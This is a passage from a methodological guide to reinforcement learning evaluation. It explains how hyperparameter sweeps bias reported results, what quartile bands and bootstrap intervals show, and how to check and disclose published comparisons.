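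The score exaggerates the difference between games and agents because it uses the most extreme ranks. If a hyperparameter had three values and their ranks were random, the score would average 0.44 over two agents but would be close to 1 over 26 games, since each value would almost certainly come first in some game and last in another. Obando-Ceron and colleagues treat values with overlapping intervals as tied, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The reversals in individual games are stronger evidence. For example, DER normally counts ten future rewards directly in each update, and counting only one made its score on Gopher about 28 times higher.

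They conclude that no single set of hyperparameters will do well in every environment, and they criticise tuning on three to five games. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* reports somewhat more encouraging results, at least for learning from fixed datasets. Default settings derived from other environments gave about half the benefit of full tuning. To see why, the researchers estimated which values were common among the best quarter of trials in each environment and checked whether the defaults fell in that range. They did in 61% to 83% of cases, depending on the algorithm, compared with 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search range. Good regions are often wide and partly shared across environments, so one configuration can do fairly well in most of them without being the best in many.

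### When one configuration is the wrong test

Someone with a single task, such as running a particular water treatment plant in simulation, wants the best configuration for that task, and how that configuration performs on other tasks is irrelevant. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to say whether they aim to solve a simulator or are using it as a stand-in for learning in the real world. If the aim is to solve the simulator, tuning hyperparameters in it is legitimate.

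Tuning in each simulator is a misleading stand-in for learning on real equipment, because a sweep can discard its failed runs without penalty. An agent learning there loses real reward with every bad configuration it tries. Fixing the configuration in advance is closer to what such an agent would face. The cross-environment benchmark only partly achieves this, since its configuration still comes from a sweep in the same environments the paper reports results for.

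The result also depends on which environments the researcher includes. Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that adding easy environments, in which every configuration does well, could make a method appear less sensitive, although normalisation partly counteracts this. The choice of environments affects ordinary comparisons too. The *JumpStart* researchers tuned ten algorithms on each of 57 datasets and then drew random subsets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their summary measures in about 25% of subsets of 10 datasets and about 15% of subsets of 20. By searching, they could also find, for each of three algorithms, a subset of 10 to 12 datasets on which it came clearly first.

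The normalisation can also change the choice. In the example with three learning rates, suppose the pool also contains nine runs of a baseline, which all score 2,400 in Hopper and come last in the other two environments. The low rate now averages 0.62 and the medium rate 0.60, so the low rate becomes the choice even though the method's own runs haven't changed. A researcher can check for this by repeating step 3 with another normalisation, which needs no new training.

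An average can also hide a very poor score in one environment, as with DeepQ in Cliff World. Patterson and colleagues tried choosing the configuration with the best score in its worst environment, which made their simulated rankings slightly steadier. But under this rule, improving a method anywhere except its worst environment doesn't raise its score. Because step 4 re-runs the chosen configuration in every environment, researchers can report each environment's score beside the average, so readers will see any collapse.

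Castro (2025) goes further and recommends that researchers ideally tune methods on one set of environments and compare them only on another, with no overlap between the two. Castro notes that Atari researchers once kept a separate group of games for tuning but now do so less often. The paper also shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically with the choice of games.

Tuning and testing in separate environments gives a fairer measure of how a method will do on a new problem. But the simulations with two tuning tasks show that this measure is unreliable when the tuning set is small, because a different pair of tasks would have given a different configuration. With 20 environments, a researcher comparing A and B could split them into five groups of four, tune both methods on four of the groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. *JumpStart*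 tested its defaults this way, with five groups of five environments. The procedure needs only one sweep over all the environments, because the researcher can reuse its scores to choose a configuration for each test group. The researcher then re-runs each chosen configuration on new seeds only in its test group, which had no part in the choice.

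## Reporting quartiles and intervals, and checking a published comparison

After the test runs, the researcher has to show readers how much each method's scores vary and how far to trust the comparison. Many papers plot the median learning curve with a shaded band between the quartiles. *Breaking the Grid* (2026), which deals with agents that choose among a very large number of actions, plots the median and interquartile range of ten runs this way. The band shows how much the runs vary, not how accurately the researcher knows the median.

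### What a quartile band shows

With five seeds, the 25th and 75th percentiles are the second and fourth scores in order. As the researcher adds seeds, the band between them settles around the method's true quartiles. For A and B, whose runs have a true mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, those quartiles are 933 and 1,067. The standard error of the median, however, keeps shrinking, from 54 points with five seeds to about 12 with 100.

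Counting coin flips gives the chance that the band contains the true median. Each run has a 50% chance of landing below the true median, so five runs are like five tosses of a fair coin. The true median lies between the second and fourth scores if exactly two or three of the runs fall below it. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, 10 have two runs below and 10 have three:

$$\frac{\binom{5}{2}+\binom{5}{3}}{2^5} = \frac{20}{32} = 62.5\%$$

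This holds for any continuous distribution of scores. The same count gives the other rows:

| Seeds | Band | Chance of containing the true median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2nd to 4th run | 62.5% |
| 5 | Lowest to highest run | 93.75% |
| 10 | 3rd to 8th run | 89% |
| 20 | 5th to 16th run | 99% |

A quartile band is therefore a weak confidence interval for the median with five seeds and a very conservative one with 20. Readers who treat every shaded band as a 95% interval will overestimate the coverage of some bands and underestimate that of others.

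With five seeds, the band also describes the spread poorly. Five scores divide the number line into six stretches, and a new run is equally likely to land in any of them. Only two lie between the second and fourth scores, so on average the band contains a third of future runs instead of half. To describe the spread more reliably, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which widens the observed percentiles to allow for the small sample. It takes 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from the lowest to the highest score contains at least 90% of future runs.

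Some papers instead shade one standard error on either side of the mean. With five runs whose scores are normally distributed, that band contains the true mean about 63% of the time. Patterson and colleagues advise against it because it is like a confidence interval with a low confidence level. They think it more sensible to choose a confidence interval and report that.

Quartiles over configurations instead show how hard a method is to tune. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tuned methods for teams of cooperating agents and drew a box plot of 50 configurations for each method on each task. Each point is one configuration's average over three seeds. Roy notes that the new methods had higher upper quartiles than the baselines and suggests that they are more robust to hyperparameters. The quartiles also depend on the search range. Roy's search drew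 one learning rate from 0.00000001 to 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, and every winning configuration used a value above 0.00001. Three fifths of the draws were below 0.00001, so the lower part of each box probably describes settings that nobody would choose.

### What selection does to the band

In a single-stage sweep, the winning configuration's quartiles come from the same runs used to select it. With five runs per configuration, a high median requires at least three high scores, which raise the whole interquartile band.

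For an ordinary configuration of A or B, the band runs from 950 to 1,050 on average. For A's winner, it runs from about 1,010 to 1,120, and for B's winner from about 1,030 to 1,160. Both winners' bands typically lie above 1,000, the true score of every configuration. The winner's band contains the true median in about 41% of sweeps for A and 31% for B, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary configuration. Sweeping more configurations lowers the winners' percentages further, and readers can't detect the problem from the chart.

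Checking whether two quartile bands overlap is not a test of the difference between the methods either. Suppose two methods are identical and a researcher runs each with five seeds, so the quartiles are each method's second- and fourth-lowest scores. The ten scores can fall in 252 equally likely orders, and in 52 of them one method's upper quartile is below the other's lower quartile. The bands are therefore separate in about 21% of such experiments. Bands can also overlap heavily when the difference is real. Suppose one method is truly 50 points better, each has 200 seeds, and the bands are about 135 points wide. The bands mostly overlap, yet the gap is about five standard errors.

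Confidence intervals are more useful here, but requiring that two of them not overlap is too strict a test for a difference. If two means have equal standard errors s, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the means exceeds about 3.9s, whereas a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds about 2.8s. Patterson et al. and Agarwal et al. both recommend reporting an interval for the difference.

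### An interval for the difference

The bootstrap builds such an interval by resampling the scores. Suppose that the researcher has re-run the winners of A and B on five test seeds each:

| Method | Test scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 920, 960, 1,010, 1,040, 1,120 | 1,010 |
| B | 950, 1,000, 1,030, 1,090, 1,180 | 1,050 |

B leads by 40 points. The researcher draws five of A's scores at random, with repeats allowed, and does the same for B. One draw might give 960, 960, 1,010, 1,120 and 920 for A, which average 994, and 1,000, 1,090, 1,090, 950 and 1,180 for B, which average 1,062. The difference in this draw is 68. After 10,000 draws, the researcher sorts the differences and removes the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining differences range from about −50 to 130, so the researcher can't tell from these runs which method is better.

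The scores must come from test seeds. Bootstrapping the winners' sweep runs would put an interval around the inflated gap.

The bootstrap interval is also too narrow with few seeds, because resampling can only repeat the scores that occurred. For the example above, a t-interval, which accounts for uncertainty in the standard deviation, runs from about −80 to 160. If scores are normally distributed, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval for the difference contains the true value about 88% of the time with five seeds per method and 82% with three.

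A 95% bootstrap interval for the mean of three scores always runs from the lowest score to the highest, so it adds nothing to the raw scores. A resample has a 1/27, or 3.7%, chance of containing only the lowest score, and the same chance of containing only the highest. Both are more than the 2.5% cut off at each end. By the coin-flip count, this range contains the true median 75% of the time.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) adds an extra reward to PPO and compares the result with plain PPO on ten Atari games, using the same three seeds for both. On a scale where an average human scores 100%, the method's margins in median score were +4.0, −43.2 and +51.1 percentage points, an average of 4. The bootstrap interval is just the range of the three margins, −43 to 51, and a t-interval runs from about −113 to 121. With margins this variable, three seeds give almost no evidence about whether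 the extra reward helps.

Other evidence also indicates that three to five seeds are too few for the bootstrap. Agarwal and colleagues drew small samples from 200 runs of DER and found that intervals were too narrow with three runs, even when pooled across 26 games. *How Many Random Seeds?* compares two methods with five seeds each. The interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564, and a significance test gave p = 0.031, though the paper notes that the true error rate may be higher because of the test's assumptions. Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, examined rankings over whole sets of environments and concluded that bootstrap intervals need at least 100 seeds per method and environment. Ranking methods over a set of environments is harder than comparing two methods in one environment, so 100 isn't a general minimum.

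Rare failures are a separate problem. In a version of Puddle World where one DQN run in 20 went badly wrong, Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals. But at that failure rate, 20 runs have a 36% chance of including no failures. Patterson and colleagues also tried the sample Bernstein interval, which makes weaker assumptions. It covered the true mean, but it was so wide that they needed up to 1,000 runs to tell DQN from another method, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

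Adding a seed narrows an interval most when there are few seeds. The half-width of a 95% t-interval for one mean is 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with 20. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, shows a similar pattern. With three seeds, the order of the methods was unclear, and beyond five, each extra seed narrowed the intervals only slightly on most tasks. With ten, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean on the hardest tasks.

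A researcher can sometimes get a narrower interval by pairing runs, which means training both methods on the same seeds and bootstrapping the per-seed differences in score. If paired scores have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/N}$, so pairing helps only when seeds that give one method high scores tend to do the same for the other. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), all variants share 50 training seeds, and the intervals come from 50,000 resamples of those seeds.

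Sharing a seed number is not always enough to pair the runs. Patterson and colleagues point out that initializing networks of different sizes draws different amounts of random numbers, so with one global seed the environment starts in a different state for each method. Separate seeds for the agent and the environment avoid this. Even so, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* cautions that its paired runs share a seed label and a game, but the agents' experience diverges.

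### How to check a published comparison

A reader can often estimate from a paper's appendix how much of a reported gap selection could explain:

1. Find the number of configurations and the number of seeds per configuration for each method.
2. Find out whether the reported runs helped to choose the winner.
3. Find out how the researchers tuned the baseline, and whether it used the same network, training length and environment version.
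4. Estimate the standard deviation of single runs from the band or the error bars.
5. If the reported runs did choose the winner, calculate each method's optimistic bias, which is the standard error of one configuration's score times the expected maximum of K standard normal numbers.
6. Compare the difference between the biases with the claimed gap.

The answer to step 2 can be "partly". Suppose researchers run two variants of a method on five seeds each, then run the better-scoring one on five more and report all ten runs. If the variants are equally good, the higher five-seed average is too high by about 0.25 standard deviations of a single run. Including the five new runs halves this error to about 0.13, which is small compared with the noise.

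For step 3, readers can check whether baseline scores were copied from an earlier paper. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* notes that researchers sometimes copy scores between papers that used different versions of an environment. Differences in the network can also matter more than the new idea. On one seed in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, PPO scored 56% with an older network and 153% with a newer one, and adding the method's extra reward raised the score to 157%. Comparing the full method with PPO on the older network would show a gain of about 100 points, but only four of them came from the extra reward.

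Step 4 depends on what the error bars show. With five seeds, a quartile band is on average about one standard deviation wide. If the paper gives a standard error, multiplying it by the square root of the number of seeds gives the standard deviation. Individual scores are more useful still, and Li and colleagues list them in their appendix. Their evolved version of DQN reached Cartpole's maximum of 500 on two of three seeds, and the main table gives a spread of ±69. The mean is about 451, so the error bar reaches 520, which is above the maximum score.

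### The check on the running example

Suppose the paper on method B reports that the sweep covered 12 configurations of A and 96 of B, with five seeds each, and that the curves show runs from the sweep itself. The medians are 1,087 for A and 1,134 for B, and the bands are about 110 and 130 points wide.

The average width suggests a standard deviation of about 120 for single runs and a standard error of 64 for a five-seed median. The expected maximum is 1.63 standard errors for 12 configurations and 2.49 for 96, so the estimated biases are 105 points for A and 160 for B. The 55-point difference is larger than the reported gap. These estimates are somewhat high (the true biases are 87 and 134) because the winning configuration's band tends to be wider than an ordinary one.

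The calculation treats all configurations of a method as tied. If only B's configurations are tied, A's bias could be close to zero, so a cautious reader should check whether the gap exceeds B's entire estimated bias, which is 160 points here. A gap that fails this check may still be real, but the paper's runs aren't enough to show that.

### The check on a real paper

Roy reports enough detail to check the comparison fully. The baseline is MADDPG, a version of DDPG for several agents that learn together. One of the new methods, CoachReg, trains the agents to switch between behaviours at the same moment. Roy tried 50 random configurations of each method on each of four tasks, with three seeds per configuration, then retrained the best configuration from each search on ten seeds for twice as long and reported the mean with its standard error.

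The last two columns below estimate how large the bias would have been if Roy had reported the sweep's scores instead. For MADDPG on Spread, the standard error of 6 implies a standard deviation of 19 for single runs and a standard error of 11 for a three-seed average. The expected maximum for 50 configurations is 2.25 standard errors, so the estimated bias is 25. The interval for CoachReg's lead is a t-interval based on the reported standard errors.

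| Task | MADDPG | CoachReg | CoachReg's lead | 95% interval for the lead | Sweep bias, MADDPG | Sweep bias, CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 159 ± 6 | 210 ± 12 | 51 | 22 to 80 | 25 | 49 |
| Bounce | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 7.4 ± 1.2 | 3.4 | −0.8 to 7.6 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Compromise | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 13.0 | 9.7 to 16.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Chase | 834 ± 80 | 949 ± 54 | 115 | −90 to 320 | 328 | 222 |

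If Roy had reported the sweep's scores, the difference in selection bias could have accounted for half of CoachReg's lead on Spread, even with equal searches, because CoachReg's runs were noisier there. On Chase, the difference would have favoured MADDPG by about 107 points. Retraining with ten seeds removes these biases if all ten were new. If they included the three tuning seeds, at most about three tenths of the bias could carry over, which would add about 7 points to CoachReg's lead on Spread.

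CoachReg's lead over MADDPG is therefore clear on Spread and Compromise, but ten seeds are too few to tell whether it leads on Bounce and Chase. On Spread, a version without the synchronising signal scored 221, slightly more than the full method, so the signal doesn't explain the gain there. Roy also writes that TeamReg, another new method, significantly improves performance on Spread and Bounce. On Bounce, TeamReg scored 5.8 ± 1.3, a lead of 1.8 over MADDPG with a standard error of 2.1, so this result doesn't support the claim.

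It remains to check whether the baseline was tuned fairly. MADDPG and CoachReg were given 50 configurations each, which did not favour CoachReg, because it had seven hyperparameters to search and MADDPG had four. However, the search range for the ratio between two learning rates may have been too narrow. For the five main methods on four tasks, 8 of the 20 winning configurations had a ratio in the top twentieth of the range, where we would expect one by chance. Some searches reused the same random draws, so the eight are not independent. Still, three of them belonged to MADDPG and two to CoachReg, so a wider range might have improved both methods.

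### What to disclose

A few sentences in an appendix can make this kind of check possible. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs only one to report 200 tuning trials per search and a seed offset of 100,000 that keeps the tuning seeds apart from the evaluation seeds. Dierkes and colleagues give their budget in full training runs (133 for PPO and 80 for SAC), along with three seeds per configuration and ten additional seeds for each winner. The following list combines such examples with the advice of Eimer and colleagues and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

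- the hyperparameters, ranges and search method for every method, including the baseline, and the source of any inherited settings
- the number of configurations, seeds per configuration and training steps per run for every method
- the rule for ranking configurations, including the metric, the choice of checkpoint and the way of combining seeds
- the tuning seeds and test seeds, and whether any reported run also helped to choose the winner
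- the winning configuration for each method and environment, with its tuning score beside its test score
- the score of every test run, including failed runs
- what the shaded band shows, and an interval for the difference between methods, with the way of calculating it
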